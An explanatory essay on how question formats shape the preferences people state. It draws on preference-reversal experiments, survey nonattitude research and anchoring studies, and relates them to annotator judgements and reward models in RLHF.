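# Does asking people formally for their beliefs and values distort what they think?

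## What would it mean for a question to distort what someone thinks?

Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to state a belief, preference or value in a form that others can use. Pollsters ask survey questions, economists ask for prices, forecasters ask for probabilities, and AI companies pay people to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Each procedure fixes a response mode, the form the answer must take, such as a choice, a rating, a price or a probability. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have had reason to doubt what people who use the answers usually assume, which is that the view existed before the question and would have been the same in a different response mode.

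In May 1968 the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein interviewed a male college student who had just taken part in an experiment on gambling. Bet A gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise he lost 150. Bet B gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400, and otherwise he lost 100. He chose between the bets three times and took B each time. He also priced each bet three times, putting B at 400 every time and A at 500, 650 and 550. He preferred to play B but put a higher price on A. On average A pays about 385 points and B about 386, so their average payoffs give no reason to rank one above the other.

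Lichtenstein pressed him on it, in an exchange recorded in Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein* and in the transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic. If A was worth 550 to him, he should pay her 550 for it, then swap it for B, which he liked better, and sell B back to her for 401, since it was worth only 400 to him. He agreed to each trade and ended up with neither bet and 149 fewer points, and she could repeat the same trades. He saw the problem at once and conceded that his answers were inconsistent, but he could not find the one to change. He would be cutting his price for A to 399 "just to make myself look rational", and he would not be happier playing A.

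His answers violate procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same ordering of options. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) point out in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* that theories of physical measurement assume this kind of agreement. An object that outweighs another on a pan balance should also be heavier on any other scale. A second requirement, description invariance, is that equivalent descriptions of the options yield the same answer. A patient who accepts an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate, but refuses it when told it has a 10% death rate, violates this requirement. Economists' standard theory of choice needs both, because without them no single scale of value can represent a person's preferences.

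### Four things that can lie behind an answer

A broken invariance has several possible causes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four categories. The paper is about AI training data, but the categories apply just as well to polls and prices.

The answer may express a settled attitude, one that the person held before being asked and that persists across occasions, wordings and ways of responding. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a genuine preference, and expect it to predict what the person does and to fit with their related attitudes.

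Or the person may have put the preference together while answering, from whatever considerations the question brought to mind. Those considerations are real, even though the preference is constructed. The student seems to have done this, with a different reason for each answer. He explained his choice by talking about his chances of losing. For his price for A, he took roughly a third of 1,600 because his chance of winning was roughly a third, and he seems to have left out the 150 he stood to lose.

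A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the matter. Suppose an annotator, a person paid or recruited to judge the outputs of AI models, has to score "Hi there! How can I help you today?" from 0 to 100. She must enter a number, though the greeting gives her almost nothing to have a preference about. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between non-attitudes and constructed preferences is not sharp. They separate the two by whether the material offered any real consideration on which to build a preference.

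The remaining possibility is a measurement artifact, a pattern that comes from the instrument or from misunderstanding it. In November 1992, the Roper Organization, a polling firm, asked Americans whether it seemed possible or impossible "that the Nazi extermination of the Jews never happened". Some 22% answered "possible" and 12% did not know. The double negative had confused people, and analysts concluded that some had given the opposite of the answer they intended. As The Christian Science Monitor's *Setting the Record Straight On a Holocaust-Denial Poll* recounts, Gallup put Roper's wording to half of a sample and a clearer wording to the other half, then asked everyone a follow-up question. The share of real doubters was at most a fifth of what the original question had suggested. When Roper repeated its survey in March 1994 with a plainer question, the 22% fell to 1.1%, according to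 JTA's *New AJCommittee Poll Shows 1.1 Percent Deny Holocaust*.

"Distort" is the right word for the Roper case, because most of those respondents knew what they believed and the question garbled it. The word fits the case of the annotator and her greeting badly, since she had no view to distort. It is unclear whether it fits a constructed preference at all, and much of the dispute depends on that.

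### Noise, distortion and the limits of repetition

Interviewing ten times as many people would not have fixed Roper's question. A larger sample reduces random noise, where errors fall as often on one side of the truth as on the other, but it doesn't reduce systematic distortion, where errors tend to fall on the same side.

Suppose people's settled rating of option A is 60 on a 100-point scale, and their rating of option B is 64. Each answer misses by 10 points, up or down with equal chance, so a single answer about each option is a poor guide to which one they rate higher. But the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, to 5 points with four answers and 1 point with a hundred, so with enough answers B comes out ahead. Now suppose the response mode adds 8 points only to A, perhaps because it draws attention to something A happens to be good at. The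 average for A settles at 68, the ranking flips, and every further answer makes the wrong ranking look more certain. The ranking would have survived if the response mode had added 8 points to both options, so the harm comes from a distortion that favours some options over others.

Careless answers can also bias a survey's results in one direction, rather than only adding random error. In an opt-in internet poll, which people join by signing themselves up, 48% of young American adults said that abortion should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances. In Pew Research Center's own survey, 23% did. Pew's researchers attribute such gaps to bogus respondents who claim to be under 30 and don't give their real opinions. Because these respondents claim the same age, their errors accumulate in one group instead of cancelling out.

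The student's answers show both noise and distortion. His prices for A ranged over 150 points, which is noise. But all three were well above his price for B. If they had scattered evenly around a true worth of 400 or less, all three would have landed above 400 at most one time in eight. For one student that is only suggestive. The evidence is stronger because Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted the direction of the conflict, now known as a preference reversal, and found it in many other people.

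Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. One way to check it, called test-retest, is to ask the same person the same question later and compare the answers. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos heavy is reliable but not valid. The student's answers were very reliable, since he chose B all three times and priced A above B all three times. But if he had one true ranking of the two bets, at least one of these procedures failed to capture it.

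Reliability can also mislead when nobody has made a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues imagine two annotators, one who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Each could repeat their own scores month after month. The scores would express real preferences about different things, and asking again would not reveal the difference. Low reliability is itself a warning, because a measurement that gives different results each time cannot capture much of anything stable. Even that check is often missing in AI work. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on safety testing in mental health, cites a review of major papers on training AI with human feedback, most of which give no figures for agreement between annotators.

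### How comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that annotators prefer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show annotators pairs of replies to the same prompt and use the annotators' choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply an annotator would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher scores from the reward model.

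In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), someone asked two chatbots who the South African president was. One replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second reply. The record shows that choice, but not the reason for it or how strong the preference was.

To get from picks to scores, engineers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each reply a number r and ties the numbers to choices:

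P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

If r_A is 2 and r_B is 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so annotators should pick A about 73 times in 100. Training starts from the observed picks and adjusts the scores to make those picks as probable as possible. If annotators pick A three times in four, the best-fitting gap is about 1.1. Only gaps matter, since adding the same amount to every score changes no probability. A format that makes every reply look better by the same amount therefore has no effect on the gaps, but one that makes long replies look better, for example, trains the reward model to favour length.

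The formula assumes that a stable quantity r lies behind each answer and that the picks reflect it with some noise. In its basic form, it also assumes that all annotators share the same r. If the picks split evenly between two replies, the fitted gap is zero whether the annotators found the replies equally good, had no view and clicked at random, or fell into two firmly opposed camps of equal size.

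Defenders of standard practice reply that inconsistencies are small and average out over many judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this assumption is reasonable where one reply is plainly better. But on contested and value-laden material, they find that some of the inconsistency runs in one direction, so averaging cannot remove it. The issue still matters in practice. RLHF is now only one part of how companies train models after the initial stage, but Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers.

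### Two claims

One claim is that a question format only measures an existing view with error, as a bad thermometer mismeasures body temperature. The other is that the format partly creates the view it reports. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, illustrated the difference with an old joke about baseball umpires, in which one calls pitches as he sees them and another insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them". After reviewing two decades of experiments, he supported the second claim, concluding that preferences are "often constructed—not merely revealed" when they are elicited.

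If question formats only measure views people already hold, then finding and removing the errors should bring a person's choices, ratings and prices into line, and the answer they all give is that person's view. But if formats help create views, careful and well-informed people may keep giving different answers to equivalent questions, with no further fact about which answer is theirs.

Neither claim has to hold everywhere. Slovic was describing decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, surgery or the environment. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic argue in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2012) that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. On that account, someone may care steadily about clean air and still have no price for it until an economist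 asks. The 1968 student's case can be read either way. He could not name a price for A that was both consistent and honest, which suggests that there was no single ranking to find, but he also told Lichtenstein that he would need a lot more time to think.

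## Do people have a view before they are asked?

The 1968 student had no fixed ranking of his two bets, perhaps because he had spent only a short time with them. People seem more likely to have settled opinions about politics, because they hear the same issues argued over for years. Between 1956 and 1960, the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed the same Americans three times, about two years apart, and asked them the same policy questions each time.

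In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of answers from people who had been interviewed more than once. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had flipped coins. People's answers to policy questions were far less correlated between interviews than their answers about which party they identified with. Later interviews gave similar results. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports that only around half of Americans gave the same answer when asked questions about Russia and about government services twice in 1980, six months apart. About 30% would have done so by chance.

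Converse also found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers just as accurately as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the more recent answers would have been the better predictor. He concluded that the public consisted of a small group whose opinions never changed and a much larger group who answered at random. This model fitted almost perfectly on the question of whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power, where he put fewer than 20% of the electorate in the group with real opinions. It fitted less well on other issues.

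Suppose, under this model, that 30 people in 100 hold a fixed position and the other 70 flip a coin at every interview. The 30 always repeat their answer and, by luck, so do 35 of the 70. In total, 65 in 100 give the same answer both times, whether the interviews are two years apart or four.

Researchers can also identify people who answer without a view by asking about something that does not exist. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked whether the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. About a third of respondents gave an opinion, but about a tenth or less did when the question offered a way to say they had none. Better-educated people usually say "don't know" less often than others, but they said it more often about the invented act. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, repeated the exercise with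 three invented issues and attributed the answers largely to pressure from how interviewers ask questions and treat a "don't know".

These experiments show that people will answer questions on which they have no view, but not that they do so on real issues. Even under pressure, about two-thirds of the 1980 respondents declined to judge the Public Affairs Act. Some of those who did judge it may have guessed what it did, or disliked federal laws in general. Their answers would then reflect that guess or dislike rather than a view of the act itself.

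### Vague questions or empty minds?

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same interviews and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He assumed that people have real opinions but that vague questions and answer categories make their answers vary from one occasion to the next. On his estimates, this vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. He also found that the amount of error in answers differed only slightly between kinds of people, which makes it harder to blame uninformed respondents. He pointed out that Converse had needed to rewrite the questions for members of Congress, who found the simple wording hard to answer.

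The same data can support both men. Suppose all 100 people hold a fixed position, but each reports it correctly only 77% of the time. Two answers from the same person match if both are right or both are wrong, and the probability of that is 0.77² + 0.23², or about 0.65. That is again 13 in 20, however long the gap between the answers. If the two sides are equally popular, both accounts also predict that the same share of people, a little under half, will give one answer three times running. So the pattern that persuaded Converse cannot show whether most people have no opinion or everyone has one that the question records badly. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, also rejected the idea that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because a person's answer can vary over time even if they have an attitude.

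Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, tried to reduce the error by averaging people's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as government's role in the economy. The averages were much more stable than single answers, and with enough questions they were almost as stable as party loyalty.

Averaging reduces random error across questions just as it does across repeated answers to one question, and a standard formula gives the size of the gain. Let r be the reliability of a single question, here the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting views. Averaging k equally good questions on the same subject leaves the variation from lasting views as it was, but cuts the variation from errors to a kth of its size:

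reliability of the average = r / (r + (1 - r)/k)

If r is 0.3, five questions raise the reliability to 0.68, ten to 0.81 and twenty to 0.90.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, and they may not be. *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) separates error tied to the question from error tied to the occasion. A bad day, or a story in that morning's news, can push every answer in an interview the same way, and asking more questions will not remove that error. Averaging also discards what is specific to each question, such as when someone may lean steadily towards government spending but have no view on public housing.

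A reliable average doesn't prove that everyone has a view, either. Suppose the same 30 people in 100 take a consistent left or right position on all ten questions, and the other 70 flip a coin for each answer. The coin-flippers' averages fall mostly near the middle, the steady people's averages stay at the ends, and the correlation between two interviews is again 0.81. This is an extreme case, and Converse thought that different issues engaged different people, but a milder version could also produce a fairly reliable average.

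Better evidence against Converse comes from comparing people who differ in political sophistication. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* used repeated interviews from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, with several questions per subject, and found stable preferences among the less sophisticated as well. This makes it unlikely that most of the public answers at random, but it does not show why any particular answer changed. Lauderdale divided people's answers into ideology, stable personal views and instability, but the instability category still combined measurement error with non-attitudes.

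### Answering from whatever comes to mind

In May 1987 a teacher told an interviewer that government should spend more on services because the country faced a crisis in education. A month later the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. Zaller and Feldman built a theory of survey answers around cases like this.

Zaller and Feldman call a reason for favouring one side of an issue a "consideration", and they assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. In their model, a question brings some of these to mind, partly by chance, though recent thoughts are more likely to come up. People then answer by averaging the considerations that have come to mind.

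Suppose 80% of a person's considerations favour more spending. If she answers from one consideration picked at random, she will give the same answer on two occasions 68% of the time. If she thinks of three and goes with the majority, the figure rises to 81%. So people who think about a subject a lot should give steadier answers, even if their positions are no more fixed than other people's.

This account differs from both earlier ones. Under Converse's model the teacher had no attitude, yet the teacher gave strong reasons both times. Achen would look for one true opinion behind the vague wording, but Zaller and Feldman doubt that one exists. The balance of considerations stays fairly constant, which explains why averages can be stable when single answers are not. The teacher's answers might average out to a moderate view that the teacher never expressed. In the terms used earlier, these answers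 are constructed preferences.

To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman had people describe what had gone through their minds as they answered. Among those whose remarks all supported the same side across two interviews, 87% to 96% gave the same answer both times, depending on the issue. Among those whose remarks were evenly split, 50% to 59% did, though these groups had no more than 11 people each. Under the theory, discussing a question first should also steady people's answers by bringing more considerations to mind. Half the sample had to discuss the main ideas in each question before answering it, but their answers were no steadier overall, and less politically aware people became less consistent. Zaller and Feldman suggest that explaining oneself may bring up too many reasons and too few feelings.

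Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, think that all these accounts leave out human randomness. They mostly asked people to choose between two hypothetical political candidates, then asked the identical question again a few minutes later, after several similar ones. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer. Neither improving the wording of four standard survey questions nor placing the same cue before both versions of a question significantly changed how often people switched.

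In eight further experiments, Jenke and King told people how likely each candidate was to be the better one. In one version, Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better, and participants voted in four separate contests. Voting for A every time is the best policy, but across the eight experiments about half the participants did not consistently choose the candidate more likely to be better. Jenke and King conclude that people can know which option is better and still choose partly at random.

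The 23% is ambiguous in the same way as Converse's 13 in 20. It could mean that 46% of people answer as if by coin flip, or that everyone gives their usual answer 87% of the time. The voting experiments favour the second reading, since the participants had definite information to go on, though some may have split their votes deliberately as a hedge. The wording tests have two limits. If people misread a question the same way twice, as many may have with Roper's double negative, their answers will be stable but wrong. An interval of minutes is also too short to detect the kind of change seen in the teacher. Zaller and Feldman found that conflict between a person's remarks across the two interviews predicted whether they would switch answers, but conflict within a single interview hardly did.

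### Does offering "don't know" help?

If some people have no view, surveys can let them say so, and this can change the results considerably. In Zaller and Feldman's survey, half the sample could choose an explicit "no interest" option. Among the least politically aware, an average of 38% gave no opinion when they had this option and 4% when they did not. Among the most aware, the figures were 16% and 3%.

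Offering a "no opinion" option apparently removes some real opinions from survey data as well as non-attitudes. Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested the option in nine experiments, published in 2002. People chose it more often if they had less education, were late in a survey or were making little effort. Tiredness can explain why someone avoids a question, but not why they would have no view on it. The remaining answers were also no more consistent over time, as they should have been if the option mainly removed people without views.

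Zaller and Feldman's own figures seem to support the opposite conclusion. They asked people about job guarantees twice, a month apart. Among less politically aware people, the correlation between the two answers was 0.68 for those who could say they had no interest and 0.45 for those who could not. But only the people without that option had to discuss the question before answering, so either difference could explain the lower correlation.

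Offering a "don't know" option stops some people from inventing answers but lets others withhold opinions they do hold. Less educated people choose it more often, so the results can also over-represent the opinions of more educated people. The same trade-off applies to a "no preference" button in a study of moral dilemmas.

### When answers hold steady

How much an issue matters to someone personally seems to make the clearest difference to whether they already have a view on it. Converse found that people who had shown concern about an issue without prompting gave answers on it that were nearly as stable as party loyalty. Zaller later accepted that his theory had overlooked groups like these, whose attitudes are harder to shape.

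The effect of knowledge is less settled. Zaller and Feldman report that people who do well on tests of political information give steadier answers, but Achen found little difference between more and less sophisticated people, as did *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*. The kind of knowledge may matter. Jenke and King note that Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) found steadier answers among voters who understand an issue in the same way as their party.

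People answer concrete questions more consistently than abstract ones. In the Michigan interviews, answers about jobs and school desegregation were more stable than answers about foreign aid or the proper role of private business. Jenke and King found that almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their answer to a long question asking where they stood on a seven-point scale of environmental regulation. Some of that difference comes from having seven options, since moving from 5 to 6 counts as a change. Such a small move barely lowers the correlation between people's earlier and later answers, which may be why Alwin and Krosnick's *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* found that questions with more options tended to be more reliable across 96 attitude measures.

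Attention also matters. People who spent about two seconds on Jenke and King's candidate question switched as often as they would have by choosing at random. The rate was lower among people who spent longer, but it levelled off at 22% after about ten seconds. People who said they had been very preoccupied before the survey switched 13 percentage points more often than those who said they had not been at all.

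Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator choosing between two chatbot replies sometimes has a more direct task than someone answering a question about abstract preferences. They add that even sophisticated people may lack stable opinions on questions they have never considered, so only repeated ratings can show how stable an annotator's choices are.

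## Why do choosing, pricing and rating give different rankings?

Stable answers can still conflict with each other, as the 1968 student's choices and prices did. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments designed to find out how common such conflicts are. The student took part in the last of them.

In the first experiment, 173 students considered pairs of imaginary bets like this one:

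- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The safe bet pays 0.99 × $4 - 0.01 × $1 on average, or $3.95. The long shot pays 0.33 × $16 - 0.67 × $2, or $3.94. The students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each. They chose the safe bet about half the time. When they did, they priced the long shot higher in 83% of cases. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher in only 6% of cases.

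These students were not indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and their ratings averaged about 3.1 when they chose the safe bet, whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice. Random error does not explain the pattern either. Suppose everyone has one true ranking of each pair but sometimes misreports it, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. If half of the true rankings favour each bet, the two kinds of conflict should be equally common. But 42.5% of all responses showed the predicted conflict and 3.1% the opposite one. Lichtenstein and Slovic also let the split between true rankings vary, and no split could reproduce their results.

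The 14 students in the third experiment played for real money, under a selling procedure that economists still use. Each student named a price for a bet, and a roulette wheel then produced a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise had to play it. The procedure is meant to give students a reason to name the price the bet is really worth to them. Someone who values a bet at $4 but asks for $6 will turn down an offer of $5 and keep a bet worth only $4 to her. If she asks for less than $4, she may have to sell the bet for less than it is worth to her.

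The experimenters then took the bets to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, report 53 complete games by 44 players, seven of them dealers. A professional dealer ran the game, which took one to four hours, and players bought 250 chips worth 5 to 25 cents each.

| Experiment | Chose safe bet, then priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, then priced safe bet higher |
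|---|---|---|
| First: selling prices, imaginary money | 83% | 6% |
| Second: buying prices, imaginary money | 51% | 27% |
| Third: selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |
| Las Vegas: selling prices, real money | 81% | 10% |

The casino game also included pairs of bets that players could expect to lose money on, with one bet in each pair carrying a large possible loss. When players chose that bet over the other, they later offered to pay more to get rid of it than the other 76% of the time. This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that people quote high prices because they habitually bargain or want to keep their bets and play them. Either motive would have worked against the reversals here. The evidence is somewhat weaker than for the favourable bets, because about a third of the responses had to be dropped when players treated one bet in a pair as good and the other as bad.

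David Grether and Charles Plott began *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) by stating that they aimed to discredit the psychologists' work on preference reversal as applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made participants behave oddly. They paid some participants according to their decisions, let people say they were indifferent, and controlled for the order of the tasks and for bargaining habits. When people chose the safe bet, their pricing reversed that preference 56% of the time without incentives and 70% of the time with them.

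### Money answers give money more weight

Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people evaluate bets differently when they choose and when they price. To price an attractive bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for everything else, usually by too little. They have no such starting point when they choose. The safe bet needs hardly any adjustment because winning is almost certain, but the long shot needs a large one, so people tend to price it too high.

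Their second experiment supports this. Across 49 pairs of bets, the more the long shot's prize exceeded the other bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prizes was unrelated to which bet people chose. Possible losses strongly affected choices but not prices. Asking for buying prices instead of selling prices also reduced the mismatch between choices and prices, since people are more cautious about paying than about selling. In the first experiment, students asked $3.56 more for the long shots than those bets paid on average, while buyers in the second offered slightly less than the average payoff. The two experiments used different bets and different people, so the comparison is rough.

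Researchers later generalized the idea into a hypothesis called scale compatibility, in which a feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so people give dollar prizes a lot of weight when setting one. Slovic reviews several tests. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the money prizes with things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two should reduce reversals, and it did, from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without risk. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, people chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but 75% of the time they put a higher immediate cash value on the later one. Schkade and Johnson (1989) tracked what people looked at on a computer screen. People who reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those who did not reverse showed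 little difference.

Compatibility cannot be the whole explanation, because 24% of responses still reversed when the prizes were not money. The way people choose may also contribute. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people about two road safety programmes. One would cut annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When asked to choose between them, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would pay the extra $43 million to save 70 more lives, or about $600,000 a life.

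This is the prominence effect. The feature that people consider more important gets more weight in a choice than in a matching task, where they supply a number that makes two options equal. Picking the option that is better on the most important feature is easy to do and to defend. Filling in a missing cost forces people to decide how much money a life is worth, and most give a lower figure than their own choice would imply.

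Tversky, Sattath and Slovic drew these effects together in a theory called contingent weighting, in which the weight of each feature depends on the response mode. A simplified version for the two bets, ignoring the small losses, would be:

score = log(chance of winning) + w × log(prize)

The safe bet's chance of winning is three times the long shot's, and the long shot's prize is four times the safe bet's. The safe bet scores higher if log 3 is greater than w × log 4, that is, when w is below about 0.79. Someone who gives the prize a weight of 0.7 when choosing and 0.9 when pricing will choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, though both weights are reasonable and neither answer is careless. In the model, such reversals are easy to find in pairs like this because the two bets are close in value, so a modest change in w is enough to change their order. If the long shot's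 prize were $100, the safe bet would score higher only if w were below about 0.34.

When people rate how attractive a bet is, they rely mainly on the probabilities, as they do when choosing, so ratings also conflict with prices. Schkade and Johnson found many reversals between ratings and prices, and suggested that people anchor on the chance of winning when they rate and on the payoff when they price. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (1993), Fischer and Hawkins studied options without risk, such as products that differ in price and quality. They found that people favoured the option that was better on the most important feature most often when choosing, less often when rating, and least often when matching, which required them to give a monetary value.

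### Overpriced bets or circular preferences?

Preference reversals could also arise if people price each bet accurately but have intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Loomes and Sugden (1983) and Fishburn (1985) both proposed theories of choice that allow such preferences. If they were right, the reversals would not show that the response mode distorts people's answers.

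Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) separated the two explanations by adding a sure amount of cash. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. The experimenters then ask her to choose between each bet and a sure $5, which lies between her two prices.

- If she takes $5 over the long shot, which she said was worth $6, she has overpriced the long shot.
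- If she takes the safe bet over $5, though she said it was worth $3.80, she has underpriced the safe bet.
- If she takes the long shot over $5 and $5 over the safe bet, her choices agree with her prices. But she also chose the safe bet over the long shot, so her preferences go round in a circle.

She may also both overprice the long shot and underprice the safe bet. According to Slovic, 40% to 50% of responses in the experiment were reversals. Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive, and in the other 90% a change of response mode had changed the ranking. Nearly two-thirds of all reversals came from overpricing the long shot alone. The remaining quarter or so came from underpricing the safe bet, with or without overpricing the long shot.

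Holt (1986) and Karni and Safra (1987) had defended transitive preferences in another way. The roulette-wheel procedure makes honest pricing the best policy only if people obey all the rules of standard theory, and people who break one of the less central rules might have good reason to give a false price. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman avoided this problem by sometimes having participants play whichever bet they had priced higher. Only the order of the prices mattered then, and the reversals still appeared.

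"Overpricing" here means only that the price is too high to fit the person's choices. The experiment does not show that the choices are right. The prominence effect is a reason to doubt the choices too, since people may take the safe bet because a high chance of winning is easy to justify.

### Options seen alone and options seen together

Another difference is that people see both bets when they choose, but usually see only one at a time when they price. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students said that his valuation of the long shot had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

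*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) shows that seeing options together rather than separately can reverse their ranking, even when the response mode stays the same. In one experiment, people said what salary they would pay a programmer to work in an unfamiliar computer language. One candidate had written 70 programs in the language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, $33,200 against $31,200. People who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the experienced one and $32,700 to the one with better grades.

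Their explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. Most people know that 4.9 out of 5 is an excellent grade, but have no idea whether 70 programs is a lot until they see a candidate who has written 10. A little background information can help in the same way as a second candidate. Hsee and colleagues give the example of applicants with scores of 610 and 590 on an admissions test. Someone who knows only that the average is 500 will think both did well, but would think one is good and the other bad if told that the average is 600.

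In some of these cases, one ranking is clearly mistaken. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware valued it more than other people valued a set with those same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. That ranking is mistaken because the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more.

Seeing both options doesn't always improve the answer. In an earlier study that Hsee and colleagues describe, people considered two settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. One gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When people saw the settlements side by side, 75% found the first more acceptable, since it paid them $100 more. When they saw them one at a time, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable. Comparing the settlements draws attention to the extra $100,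 but it may also draw attention away from unfairness that would bother people when they had to live with just one of them. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the experiments don't settle whether either way of evaluating is reliable. AI companies face a similar choice when they decide whether annotators should compare two replies or score one at a time.

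### Reading attitudes to risk from a list

Economists often infer a person's price for a gamble from a series of choices between the gamble and various sure amounts, rather than asking for it directly. This price is her certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is exactly as good to her as the gamble. She is risk-averse if it is below the gamble's average payoff and risk-seeking if it is above.

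Every answer in this format is a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, but the list of sure amounts can affect the result. In *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2020) gave 240 people in Britain gambles to win or lose £400, with probabilities from 1% to 99%. On one list, the seven sure amounts rose from £1 to £400, each about 2.7 times the previous one. On another, they were evenly spaced around the gamble's average payoff. The first list produced a pattern made famous by prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of decisions under risk. People sought risk when a gain was unlikely and avoided it when a gain was likely, and did the opposite with losses. With the evenly spaced list, people avoided risk with gains and sought it with losses, whatever the probability.

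Kusev and colleagues conclude that people construct their attitudes to risk while answering, but some of the effect may be a measurement artifact that would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. The method puts a person's certainty equivalent halfway between the highest amount she rejects and the lowest she accepts. A 99% chance of £400 is worth £396 on average, so anyone sensible will accept a certain £400 instead. If she rejects every smaller amount on the first list, the formula puts her certainty equivalent at about £274, and she counts as averse to risk even if she would have refused anything below £399. A 1% chance of £400 is worth £4 on average. Someone who would sell it for £3 is averse to risk, but she rejects £2.70 and accepts £7.30, so the formula gives £5 and she counts as seeking risk.

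In their 1992 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman followed the first list with a second that had finer steps between the amounts people had rejected and accepted, which should have caught most of these errors. So the newer experiment gives strong reason to be wary of coarse lists, but is weaker evidence that the original pattern was an artifact.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

In the experiments so far, people used relevant information about the bets and products, though they weighed it differently depending on the format. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested the effect of an irrelevant starting point. They asked students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and say whether they would buy each of several products at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product,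 knowing that they might really have to buy. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered about $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered about $16.

Yet the answers made sense relative to each other. Almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. In another experiment, people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered hearing it for a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40 cents. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

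This is a problem for anyone who uses consistency to check whether a preference is real. A researcher who saw only one group's answers would find that people wanted more money for more noise, as economic theory predicts. But she couldn't tell that an irrelevant number had raised or lowered all their prices.

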